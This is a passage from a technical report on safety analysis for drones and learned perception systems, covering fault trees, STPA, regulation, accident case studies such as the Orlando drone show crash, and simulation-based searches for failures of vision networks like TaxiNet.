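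They also blame the difficulty on models that may return different results for the same input. This is less convincing for a person detector, because a trained detector normally gives the same answer to the same image every time. The scene does vary, so a miss rate describes a detector under a particular set of conditions.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of visible people in daylight over open ground and 60% at dusk under trees. If 90% of the tests take place in daylight and the rest at dusk under trees, the average miss rate is 15% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%). If half of the real searches take place at dusk under trees, the same software has an average miss rate of 35%. The 60% rate applies to the missing hiker, and using it raises the total in the fault tree from 43% to 71%. Engineers should therefore work through the tree separately for each set of conditions.

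Test flights without a failure also put only an upper limit on the failure rate. If each flight fails with probability p, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, the chance would be below 5%, so statisticians use 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is known as the rule of three.

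After 100 flights without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. With one failure in n flights, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n. To show that a false landing happens less than once in a million flights, a company would need three million flights without one. Even at Amazon's 6,000 deliveries a day, that would take 500 days, and a software update during that time could invalidate the earlier flights as evidence.

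The rule holds only if the flights are independent and resemble the missions that matter. A thousand frames of one walker are closer to a single trial than to a thousand, and 300 flights at noon reveal little about how the system performs at dusk. A flight also cannot count as failure-free if the drone reports an empty wood and nobody checks it on foot, because the drone may have missed someone. An agency therefore has to place volunteers or heated dummies in real woods at dusk, at spots the operator does not know, and count how many the system reports.

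### Project Altiscope's two trees

Project Altiscope, a drone-traffic project at Airbus's Silicon Valley unit in the late 2010s, made an early attempt to quantify drone failures. Its paper *Using Fault Trees to Compute UAV Mission Risk* describes two fault trees that both end in a crash, a collision or a near miss in the air.

In the tree for loss of control, the accident can result from trouble in any one of four branches: hardware, weather, maintenance or a "flyaway", in which the drone leaves its planned area. A flyaway requires two of four problems at once: a compass error, a lost link, lost satellite navigation or a home point that the drone cannot reach against the wind. The other tree covers crashes in which the aircraft remains controllable. These require two of three problems: a route conflict, a human error or a failure to avoid the obstacle.

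The project had no measured failure rates, so it assumed values and tested how much each event affected the result. One of its measures, Fussell-Vesely importance, gives the share of the total risk that involves an event. Damage to an arm or rotor scored 0.21, and each of four weather events scored 0.14. Compass errors and lost links scored below 0.0001. In the other tree, five events related to the operator's training, skill and judgement scored highest, also at 0.14.

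These rankings mostly reflect the project's assumptions. All four weather events tie because the project gave each the same assumed value, 0.01, and the same place in the tree. Altiscope's maintenance branch includes a failure to notice loose parts before flight, which resembles what went wrong in West Bridgford, but this supports the project's choice of events more than its numbers.

The low scores for compass errors and lost links depend heavily on the assumption that the problems occur independently. If each of the four flyaway problems has an independent 1% chance of occurring on a flight, at least two will occur together on about 6 flights in 10,000. But in one of the project's own scenarios, a nearby radio transmitter both cuts the link and disturbs the compass. If that happened on one flight in 1,000, it would add 10 cases per 10,000 flights, more than the 6 expected from coincidence.

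Applying the seven prompts also reveals failures that the project omits. For obstacle sensors, the project describes equipment failures and late avoidance commands, but not a working sensor that fails to register an obstacle. Neither tree covers an aircraft that misses the person it is searching for and then lands safely.

### What regulators ask for in late 2026

The main tool for assessing riskier drone flights in Europe is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). An international group of aviation authorities published version 2.5 in 2024. The UK introduced its own version in April 2025, and the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, adopted 2.5 later that year. Applicants use the drone's size and speed and the population below to rate the danger to people on the ground, and the chance of meeting other aircraft to rate the danger in the air. The two ratings determine which of six assurance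 levels applies. Level III has a target of one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter than the one before. By the rule of three, an applicant relying on tests alone would need 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control to show that a drone meets the level III target.

A search over empty woodland gets a mild rating because the drone could hit few people there. The recall of the drone's person detector does not affect the rating. EU drone rules also exempt police, firefighting and rescue flights unless a member state chooses to apply the rules to them, so national practice varies.

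EASA has begun to address learned models directly. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. It presents these as a response to the EU's AI Act and as a framework that could later extend to other parts of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists operational domain and AI-based risk assessment among its topics. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. These texts are proposals, so a public-safety agency cannot yet ask a supplier for a certificate of compliance with them.

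EASA classifies systems by the amount of human control. A detector that marks possible people for an operator would probably count as level 1, assistance. A drone that turned back by itself for a second look while a person supervised would be closer to level 2. A drone that marked a sector as clear with little or no real-time human review would reach level 3, advanced automation.

In the United States, the Part 108 rule would replace case-by-case permission for many flights beyond the pilot's sight. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that the rule would rely on performance requirements and on "airworthiness acceptance", in which industry consensus standards replace traditional certification. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and reopened comments on right of way in January 2026. In early December, the final rule had been under White House review since 10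 July and had a legal deadline of 7 December, according to Ryan. A report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

The standard most relevant to the detector is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. It covers how to develop a machine-learned component for aviation, from defining its operating conditions and managing its training data to verifying the finished model. The two bodies were still drafting it in mid-2025 and may have published it since. Even once published, it is binding only if a regulator or a contract requires it. A rescue service can require compliance in its next purchase contract, along with figures for the detector's recall at dusk and under trees.

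## Analysing the missing-hiker search by commands and feedback

Suppose the hiker drone flies all 15 strips, the detector runs without a fault, and the operator marks the sector as searched. The operator means that the drone has flown over the whole sector, but the commander takes the mark to mean that the hiker is probably elsewhere, so she moves the ground team. An FMEA has no obvious row for this mistake, because no part has failed.

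Engineers can look for such cases with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats an accident as a control problem, in which a person or program gave a command that was unsafe in the circumstances or withheld one that was needed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method's four steps from Leveson and John Thomas's handbook. Engineers define the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of who controls what, list the unsafe commands, and work out what could cause each one.

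### Losses, hazards and the chain of command

The hiker search has three losses to prevent: someone is killed or injured, the team fails to find the hiker in time, or the service loses its drone. The handbook's examples of losses include the loss of a mission, so the analysis treats failing to find the hiker in time as a loss from the start.

Next come the hazards:

- The drone is in the air without enough lift to stay there.
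- The propellers are turning within reach of a person.
- The drone is too close to trees, wires or people.
- The commander's map shows ground as searched although a person could still be lying there undetected.

The wrong map counts as a hazard even if the hiker happens to be somewhere else.

In the second step, engineers draw a diagram with an arrow for every command and piece of feedback. The table gives the same information for the hiker search.

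| Who or what is in control | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Commander (person) | Assigns sectors to the operator and the ground team | Shared map, radio reports |
| Remote operator (person) | Starts, changes or ends the flight; marks a sector as searched | Video, detector's markers, drone's position and battery level |
| Flight controller (conventional software) | Sets the speed of the motors; stops them | Estimates of position, height and motion |

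The person detector, the only learned model in this part of the system, supplies feedback and gives no commands. A missed detection therefore does harm only through the next command that somebody gives.

Each controller also has what STPA calls a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. The flight controller's process model is a set of stored values such as "flying" or "landed", and the operator's is what she thinks the drone has covered. Many unsafe commands would be correct if the process model were accurate.

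### Two commands that can each go wrong in four ways

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is given, withheld, mistimed, or held too long or too briefly. Engineers check every command in the diagram for these four possibilities.

| | Stop motors (flight controller) | Mark sector as searched (operator) |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The drone has landed beside the ground team, but its propellers keep turning. | The drone has searched the sector, but the commander sends people to search it again while the hiker lies elsewhere. |
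| Given | The drone is 60 m up, and it falls. | The detector had stopped, or it could not recognise people under trees at dusk. |
| Mistimed | The motors stop 3 m above the ground. | The operator marks the sector while images from the last strip are still waiting for the detector. |
| Held too briefly | The propellers restart while somebody is picking up the drone. | The mark disappears when the operator changes drones, and the replacement repeats the sector. |
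| Held too long | The false landing signal clears during the fall, but the motors stay locked. | The mark stays on the map after the operator learns that the drone's position was wrong. |

A similar restart happened in a test, when one of Amazon's MK30 drones came to rest on the ground and then made an unplanned takeoff.

The command to cut a drone's motors is a safety feature because it can end an unwanted climb, but whether it is safe depends on what is underneath. When the stray drone from the Durham swarm climbed too far and its motors cut out, it landed in a hedge 50 m outside the zone that the organisers kept clear of people, according to the AAIB.

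### From causes to requirements

In the fourth step, engineers look for loss scenarios, the chains of causes behind each unsafe control action. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causes that lead to an unsafe command from causes that stop a correct command from being carried out properly. Each scenario below leads to one requirement.

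| Command | Scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stop motors | Rain produces a false ground reading, and the flight controller stops the motors at 60 m. | Two sensors that work on different physical principles must confirm contact with the ground first. |
| Stop motors | Engineers make the height sensor more sensitive without telling the colleagues who wrote the landing rule. | Engineers must repeat the landing tests in rain, dust and smoke after every change to the sensor. |
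| Stop motors | The drone has come down in a swaying bush. The flight controller registers the movement as flight and keeps the propellers turning. | A light on the drone must show when the motors are locked, and nobody may touch it before then. |
| Stop motors | The operator orders a stop, but the phone link loses the command. | The drone must confirm the command, and the screen must warn the operator if no confirmation arrives. |
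| Mark sector | It gets dark during the search. The operator sees no markers and concludes that the wood is empty. | The software must label strips flown outside the detector's operating conditions "flown", never "searched". |
| Mark sector | The drone has landed, but the detector still has two minutes of images to process. | The software must refuse the mark until the detector has processed every image. |
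| Mark sector | The operator means "flown over" and the commander understands "nobody there". | Every mark must include the estimated chance that the drone would have detected a person. |
| Mark sector | The operator withdraws a mark, but a tablet without a signal still shows it. | Every device must show the age of its map, and the operator must announce withdrawn marks by radio. |

Some of these requirements conflict, such as the two-sensor rule and the need to stop the propellers in the bush. STPA groups the dangers they address under the same command, so engineers can see the conflict before they choose a rule.

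### Amazon's false landings in hindsight

The Pendleton crashes, in which false lidar readings led the software to stop the motors in mid-air, could be used to test STPA. An analyst using the method would have started with the command to stop the motors and asked when it would be unsafe, what could make the software register a landing during flight, and what feedback the landing rule lost when Amazon left the contact switches off the MK30.

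FMEA would have started with the ways the lidar could fail. If the team had considered a wrong reading as well as a missing one, and traced its effects through to the landing rule, they would have found the same accident. The software update is harder to find this way, because a lidar that reports weaker reflections after somebody has made it more sensitive is working as configured.

But anyone who knows how the drones crashed can use either method in a way that identifies the lidar as the problem. An analysis done beforehand would have listed this scenario among many others, and somebody would still have had to take it seriously. If Bloomberg is right about the switches on the older MK27, Amazon's engineers may even have known about the danger. The mistake may then have been to judge that the new design no longer needed the switches, and a longer list of hazards would not necessarily have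 changed that judgement.

### How the two methods compare

A fairer test is to give people the same system and compare what they find. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) did this with safety-critical software. Participants who used STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used FMEA, and 21% higher than those who used fault trees, but they took 22 minutes longer on average than the FMEA users. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use.

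Elizebeth and colleagues cite several studies in which STPA found every cause that the older methods found, plus others related to software and design. But they also cite a comparison on a car's collision-avoidance system in which STPA found more software errors and FMEA found more component failures. The second result fits the accidents in this report better. An analyst listing parts would readily include the folding motor arm at West Bridgford, while one working from commands would reach it only by asking why the drone might fail to hold its height.

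Learned models need extra work under either method. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, an extension that also covers the steps of developing a model and the separate functions inside it. For the hiker search, that would add decisions such as approving the detector for use at dusk. In the paper's comparison, standard STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA took longer and was more complex. Because the comparison comes from the researchers who proposed DeepSTPA, an independent one would be more convincing.

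The main objection to STPA is the amount of work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions (20 × 4) and 320 loss scenarios (80 × 4). Elizebeth and colleagues found 317 unsafe control actions for electric air taxis flying between London Heliport and Silverstone. They took only the 110 with the highest priority to the fourth step, where causes are worked out, and left the other 207 out of it. Those 110 still gave them 377 causal factors and 432 requirements, which they reduced to 124 distinct high-priority ones. The result was useful, since 56 of the 124 exposed gaps in existing aviation regulations, policies or procedures.

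The choice of those 110 therefore matters, but STPA itself has no way of ranking unsafe control actions. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, ranks them by combining the severity of the outcome, the and controller's position in the hierarchy, and experts' scores. On its 20-point severity scale, a complete loss of customer satisfaction scores 16, minor injuries score 10, and the loss of a single mission scores 9. An air-taxi company may accept that order, but a rescue service could not, because a hiker may die if a mission is lost.

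The group also varied the experts' scores at random to see how much the ranking changed. This test shows whether the ranking depends on one person's opinion, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

Results also depend on who draws the diagram. If the analyst leaves out the ground team's tablets, the analysis will miss the scenario with the outdated map. Elizebeth and colleagues reduced this risk by holding workshops with regulators, aircraft makers, air traffic services and helicopter pilots. A small fire department can't assemble such a panel, but it could start from published work. Plioutsias (2017) used STPA to derive safety requirements for small drones and found significant differences among manufacturers, so a list of such requirements could help a department compare products before buying.

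### The operator as a supervisor

As drones take over more of the flying, the operator's job changes from steering to supervising, which researchers describe as a move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop". Vierhauser, Islam and colleagues (2021) argue in *Hazard Analysis for Human-on-the-Loop Interactions in sUAS Systems* that this change creates new kinds of error where people and machines interact. The group, which includes Jane Cleland-Huang of the University of Notre Dame, drew up hazard trees for these interactions. In the group's own study, the trees covered a wide range of drone missions and helped users identify hazards and think about how to reduce them, but the study did not measure whether fewer accidents followed.

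A later project, *HIFuzz* (2023), adds testing. It systematically tries expected and unexpected human inputs during different tasks and records the outcomes for a safety analysis.

Approving a plan is a typical supervisor's command. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to an operator who approves or denies software-generated plans for several drones. In the hiker search, approval would be unsafe if the plan covered only 14 of the 15 strips. Denying a sound plan would also be unsafe if the drone then hovered until its battery ran low. To choose correctly, the operator needs to see the missing strip and how much battery the drone would use while waiting.

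NIST's *Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems in Public Safety* (2024) describes a February 2024 workshop where public-safety staff worked through similar problems, using five invented scenarios from NIST, the US standards institute. In one, a drone descends towards a park that has become a construction site, and system delays prevent the dispatcher from stopping it in time. In another, software analysing infrared video of a tanker crash reports people and fire in apparently random places. In a third, a second drone appears at a state fair broadcasting the same identification as the first. The response system assumes a malfunction and lands its drone nearby, and nobody sees it again. The automatic landing worked as designed, but it may have allowed someone to steal the drone.

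The participants' worries included complacency, false identifications, and the lack of a simple checklist for judging AI risks. NIST's summary of those worries does not include failure to spot a person.

### Fifty-one errors after Hurricane Ian

People make mistakes on real missions even when the aircraft flies well. *Analysis Of Human Errors In Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Murphy, Manzini and Peres, 2024) reports 51 human errors in the logs of 34 drone missions flown over Florida in the first four days after Hurricane Ian in 2022. Four missions failed to deliver usable data, 27 delivered it late or in poorer quality, and three had no recorded errors. None of the errors damaged a drone.

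In three of the failed missions, a bug in the automatic flight software turned the camera to the wrong angle after take-off. The drones flew the correct route and took pictures at the correct intervals, but the pictures were useless because the camera was not pointing straight down. The pilots could have seen this on their screens. Each failure lost the search a day over an area of intense interest to the incident commanders. Murphy and colleagues suspect that the pilots trusted the whole system because the navigation was working.

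They count these cases as human errors, because the squads failed to notice the bug and did not fly again with other software. An analyst using STPA would also ask why the pilot was the only check on the camera. The software could compare the camera's angle with the planned one and pause the mission if the two differed.

In the fourth failed mission, a squad forgot to switch on recording and missed the mistake in its check after the flight. Most of the other errors were less serious. Squads returned from 27 missions with misnamed files, which staff had to rename before commanders could use the data for evening planning.

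The logs record 13 errors before the flight, 35 after it and only three during it. The in-flight count is too low because data managers compiled the logs mainly from what the squads brought back. A pilot who nearly hit a tree but returned with good pictures would probably not appear. The logs also don't show why people made mistakes, though the squads were visibly tired.

### Green status lights at the Orlando drone show

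On 21 December 2024, a drone from a light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, hit a seven-year-old boy, who then needed open-heart surgery. Investigators described errors in setting up and supervising conventional software, and did not implicate a learned model.

According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five of the show's 500 drones failed to accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and restarted the fleet, after which all but two drones showed green. The crew removed those two and started the countdown, but nobody had sent the file with the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly, shifted position and collided.

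The NTSB published its final report in September 2026. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the flight area was 59 feet (18 m) out of place, closer to the audience. The pilot had also not updated the geofence, the virtual boundary of the flight. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) adds that someone had entered the wrong centre point in the software. The drone that hit the boy was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m per second).

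In STPA terms, the pilot's "start show" command was an unsafe control action, given with an incorrect process model. The green lights made the drones appear ready, but evidently did not confirm that they had the right file. A suitable requirement would be for the software to block the start command until every drone has confirmed its current flight path and boundary.

The pilot let the show continue after losing control of 43 drones. He told investigators that intervening could have created further hazards, and the preliminary report mentions the steps needed to pause the show and the paths of the drones still in the air. If he was right, he had no safe command available at that point, and the fault lies as much in the system's design as in his decision.

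The operator, Sky Elements, accepted the findings and now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, an independent check of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows, told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have prevented the accident. A rescue crew restarting a drone while a hiker lies injured will feel the same pressure to skip that extra run through the checklist.

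### Language models as assistants

Going through four possibilities for every command is repetitive, so several groups have tried using language models to do it. Early results were poor. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two evaluations in which at most about half of the output was correct, and a third study that found the results unreliable without human intervention.

Their own test in 2025 went better. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read diagrams, an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook to analyse. Reviewers rated 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions it generated as correct and useful, six as correct but useless, and five as wrong. They rated 49 of the 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful, and the other as correct but useless.

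The second score looks too generous. The prompt included hazards from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the loss scenarios concerned such hazards. One described a satellite that could not collect scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. Without those 22, only 27 of the 50 scenarios count as useful. The first five scenarios in the paper are all malfunctions or structural failures, the kind of problem an FMEA already finds. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have seen the handbook during training, and they did not measure how many hazards it missed.

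Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that language models cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, and write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". To prevent omissions, conventional code in their tool creates an empty slot for each type of unsafe control action for every command, and the model must fill each slot or explain why that type doesn't apply. The model therefore can't skip a type for a listed command, but it also writes the list, and any command it leaves out gets no slots.

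With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The researchers also had it analyse its own design to see whether it would find the 29 safety rules they had set for it. A strong pair of models recovered 26 of the rules, and a weaker pair recovered only 15. The count used a keyword search, so a match shows that the topic came up, not that the analysis was sound. An earlier result seemed to show full coverage, but it did not hold when the researchers repeated the test under fixed settings.

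A rescue service that uses such a tool should draw the control diagram itself and write its own list of unsafe commands before reading the model's. Otherwise its staff will mostly judge the entries the model has already listed. They are likely to remove an irrelevant entry, such as a satellite in a brake analysis, but less likely to notice that a command such as "mark sector as searched" is missing.

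## Searching for failures by computer: a taxiing network and a collision-avoidance network

A hazard analysis can include "the network misjudges the aircraft's position", but no engineer or language model can list all the images that would cause this. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256¹²⁸ forms, or about 10³⁰⁸. Nearly all look like noise, and nobody can write a simple rule to pick out the ones that look like a runway.

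Engineers can instead describe a scene with a few numbers, such as the time of day and the amount of rain, and let a computer vary them in a flight simulator. Testing every scene would still take too long. Six numbers with ten possible values each give a million scenes, and at 30 seconds per scene, one simulator running in real time would take 347 days. The computer therefore has to pick scenes that are likely to cause failures. Much of the research on how to pick them uses two systems: a network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway, and a set of networks that keeps drones away from other aircraft.

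### TaxiNet in a flight simulator

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system, for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A camera on the right wing films the runway. From each image, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its nose points away from the runway's direction. A conventional, hand-coded controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

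In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for conditions in which the system fails. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenes, runs them in the X-Plane flight simulator and scores the results. They varied six parameters: the aircraft's distance along the runway, its distance from the centreline, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Runs could start up to 8 m to one side, so the aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and had to stay there until the 30-second run ended.

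VerifAI records the margin by which each run passes or fails. With a limit of 1.5 m, an aircraft that strays at most 1.2 m has a margin of 0.3 m, and one that strays 4 m has a margin of −2.5 m. A search program can use shrinking margins to guide it towards a failure before it has found one.

In more than 4,000 random daylight runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55% of the time, and in 9% of the runs the aircraft left the runway. When the researchers repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, every run passed, so the network had caused all the failures.

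Plotting the margins against each parameter revealed three main causes of failure. In the early morning, the light was too dim. About 1,450 m down the runway, another runway crossed it and interrupted its markings, and there the aircraft veered off completely. On clear afternoons, the results were erratic even though the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it. When they switched off shadows in the simulator and changed nothing else, a test that would be impossible on a real airfield, the erratic results disappeared.

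Boeing had not told the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they began the search without knowing where the gaps in the training data were. The published figures come from a second round, after the researchers had learned those details and trained their own copy of the network, but the findings were qualitatively the same in both rounds.

### What retraining fixed and what it broke

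The researchers then retrained the network on new images, keeping the size of the training set the same.

| Training images | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random new scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New scenes spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New scenes with extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

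Retraining on varied scenes removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. The problem at the intersection was harder to fix. With the extra weight in training, the aircraft rarely left the runway there but still typically strayed by several metres, and the network did worse on the rest of the runway than the two versions trained without the extra weight.

In another attempt, the researchers took the network trained on random scenes and trained it further with 20% more images, all from the intersection. Its overall pass rate fell from 82% to 73%. When they added the same number of general images instead, the rate rose to 85%. A supplier that retrains a person detector on the cases it missed therefore needs to repeat the whole search, because checking only the old failures would not reveal new ones elsewhere.

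Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system. They also point out that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that Boeing never meant to put into service.

### Equal errors on single images, different paths on the runway

In use, such a network is part of a closed loop in which each estimate changes the steering, which changes the next image. Testing it on separate images and averaging its errors takes less effort, but the result can be badly misleading because the test leaves out this loop.

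Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give a steering law for a much smaller network that Stanford researchers trained for the same task:

steering angle = −0.74 × offset − 0.44 × heading error,

with the offset in metres and, in the example here, the angles in degrees. Suppose an aircraft starts on the centreline and rolls at 5 m/s, the camera takes one image per second, and the network's offset is wrong by 3 m in every image.

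If the error alternates between left and right, each steering correction largely cancels the previous one. By the equations of motion, an aircraft with this one's 5 m wheelbase stays within about 25 cm of the centreline. If the error is always 3 m to the right, the controller steers left until the estimated offset is zero, when the aircraft is actually 3 m left of the centreline. It crosses the 1.5 m limit on the way, after about six seconds. The network with the constant error therefore fails, and the one with the alternating error does not, although both have an average error of 3 m on single images.

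The same distinction matters for a person detector. Suppose the missing hiker is visible in five frames and the detector misses people in half of all frames. If the misses are random and independent from frame to frame, the chance that it misses her in all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If it misses the same half of hikers in every frame, for example because they wear brown jackets, the chance is 50%.

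The danger of an error also depends on where the aircraft is. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) point out in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* that the same error by a fast drone can be far more serious near a wall than in an empty hallway.

### Mapping the starts that lead off the runway

Chakraborty and Bansal looked for dangerous starting states with reachability analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the states that lead to it. They applied it to a taxiing network whose training Katz and colleagues describe. Their grid of about a million states had 101 values each for the distance from the centreline, the distance along the runway and the heading. For each state, the simulator drew one image and the network's output determined the steering.

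An algorithm then calculated a value for each state x:

V(x) = the smallest margin to the runway's edge at any time after starting from x.

If V(x) is zero or negative, the aircraft reaches the edge at some point. The algorithm computes each state's value from the values of its neighbours, so it doesn't have to simulate a whole run from every state. The calculation took 6.5 hours. The researchers estimate that the simulations would have taken 67.5 days.

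The map had more dangerous starting states on the right of the centreline, where the camera on the right wing sees less of the runway. It also had an unexpected bulge of states from which the network mistook a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the strip in the image with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on the runway. In random simulations, they needed an average of 145 runs to find this failure once.

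In the dark, the network could no longer see the strip, so that failure did not occur. Elsewhere on the runway, darkness caused a different failure because the real centreline was too dim. Testing at only one place could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about night operations.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a follow-up, added time of day and cloud to the map. It reports that the aircraft's evening shadow made no significant difference, although shadows had clearly confused the network in Fremont and colleagues' study. Two networks for the same job can have different weaknesses, so a drone maker cannot rely on a competitor's list of failures.

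The grid method needs much more computing time as the number of variables grows. Chakraborty and Bansal also analysed an indoor robot with five variables, and the analysis took 6.5 days. The robot drove into a glass door because the floor was visible through the glass, and into a wall that its network apparently mistook for open space. When the researchers changed the wall's colour, the network chose a sensible path.

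### A proof that depends on an image generator

The computer tested only the points on a grid, so it could have missed a failure between them. Katz and colleagues wanted a proof that also covers every state in between.

The researchers trained a second network, an image generator, to draw the 8-by-16-pixel runway image for a given position and heading. Two extra inputs represent other variations, such as where the gaps between the centreline dashes fall. They then fed the generator's output into the taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixel values, which makes a proof feasible.

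The proof has three steps:

1. The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a program calculated limits on the steering angle that hold for every state in the cell and every allowed value of the two extra numbers.
2. From these limits, they worked out which cells the aircraft could be in one step later.
3. Working back from the cells outside the runway, they marked each cell from which some chain of steps leads there. From all other cells, the aircraft provably stays on the runway.

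The aircraft was provably safe from any point on the runway if its heading error was reasonably small. In the undecided cells, the aircraft was near an edge with its nose pointing outwards. An undecided cell isn't necessarily dangerous, because the calculated limits overestimate how far the aircraft can move. The researchers also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

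These results hold only for images the generator can draw. Its training images came from a single 200-metre stretch of runway. If that stretch has no misleading strip, the generator was not trained to draw one, and the proof does not cover an aircraft that meets one. The researchers partly checked the generator's coverage by measuring how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could draw. This check can't reveal conditions that are also missing from the training images.

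### Searching for likely disturbances

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) ran the same small network through 400 ordinary simulations under four types of cloud. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline. They then used adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program acts as the network's opponent.

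The program disturbs the image slightly once per simulated second to push the aircraft off course. The researchers assumed that small disturbances are more likely than large ones. If a run ends without a failure, the program gets a large penalty. Otherwise, its score is the sum of the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities. It therefore learns to cause a failure with the most likely disturbances it can find.

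When the program could change each pixel by up to 4% of the full brightness range, a steady push to the left took the aircraft off the taxiway in 11 steps. At 3.5%, a steady push was too weak, but the program found that turning the aircraft right and then sharply left took it off the taxiway in 21 steps. Random disturbances of the same size never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centreline. The network was most vulnerable when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes.

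These disturbances are calculated, so a real runway is unlikely to produce the exact sequence. Knowing about the weakness at the gaps is more useful, because a puddle or skid mark could affect the image in the same place.

Adaptive stress testing needs no access to a program's internal workings, so it can also test conventional software. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a test of the software that predicts an aircraft's route. In one failure, a predicted turn ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports several types of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The researchers gave these results to the system's developers, and the results contributed to its certification case.

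### From a found failure to a probability

The likelihood of one path to failure can understate the total probability of failure, because other paths may lead there too. Random simulation can estimate the total, but like real test flights, it needs an enormous number of runs when failures are rare.

Importance sampling reduces the number. The computer deliberately simulates dangerous scenes too often and then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

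estimated probability = (1 ÷ number of runs) × sum of (p ÷ q) over the failed runs,

where p is how likely the scene is in real use and q is how likely the computer was to choose it.

Suppose dusk searches under trees make up 1% of a drone's missions, one in 100 of them fails, and no other missions fail. The true failure rate is then one in 10,000. If the computer draws half of its scenes from dusk searches, 10,000 runs include 5,000 of them and produce about 50 failures. Each failure counts as 0.02, which is the searches' real share of missions (0.01) divided by their share of the runs (0.5). The 50 failures therefore add up to 1, giving an estimate of one in 10,000. Drawing the same number of runs at real mission frequencies would produce about one failure, too few for a reliable estimate.

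The computer also has to find the dangerous scenes. Fremont and colleagues used cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts its choice of scenes towards those that caused failures. At first, 10% of the runs started between 1,400 and 1,600 m down the runway, where the intersection is. After about 1,200 runs, the program had raised the probability of that range to about 79% without using a map.

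*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents a method that both searches for failures and estimates their probability. The method builds a statistical model to predict where failures occur, uses it to choose the next simulations, and then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling. The paper applies the method to a neural network that detects runways in simulated images.

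The estimate depends on p, which must come from weather records or past missions. Like a detector's average miss rate, it is wrong if the assumed mix of conditions is wrong, and running more simulations doesn't correct it.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

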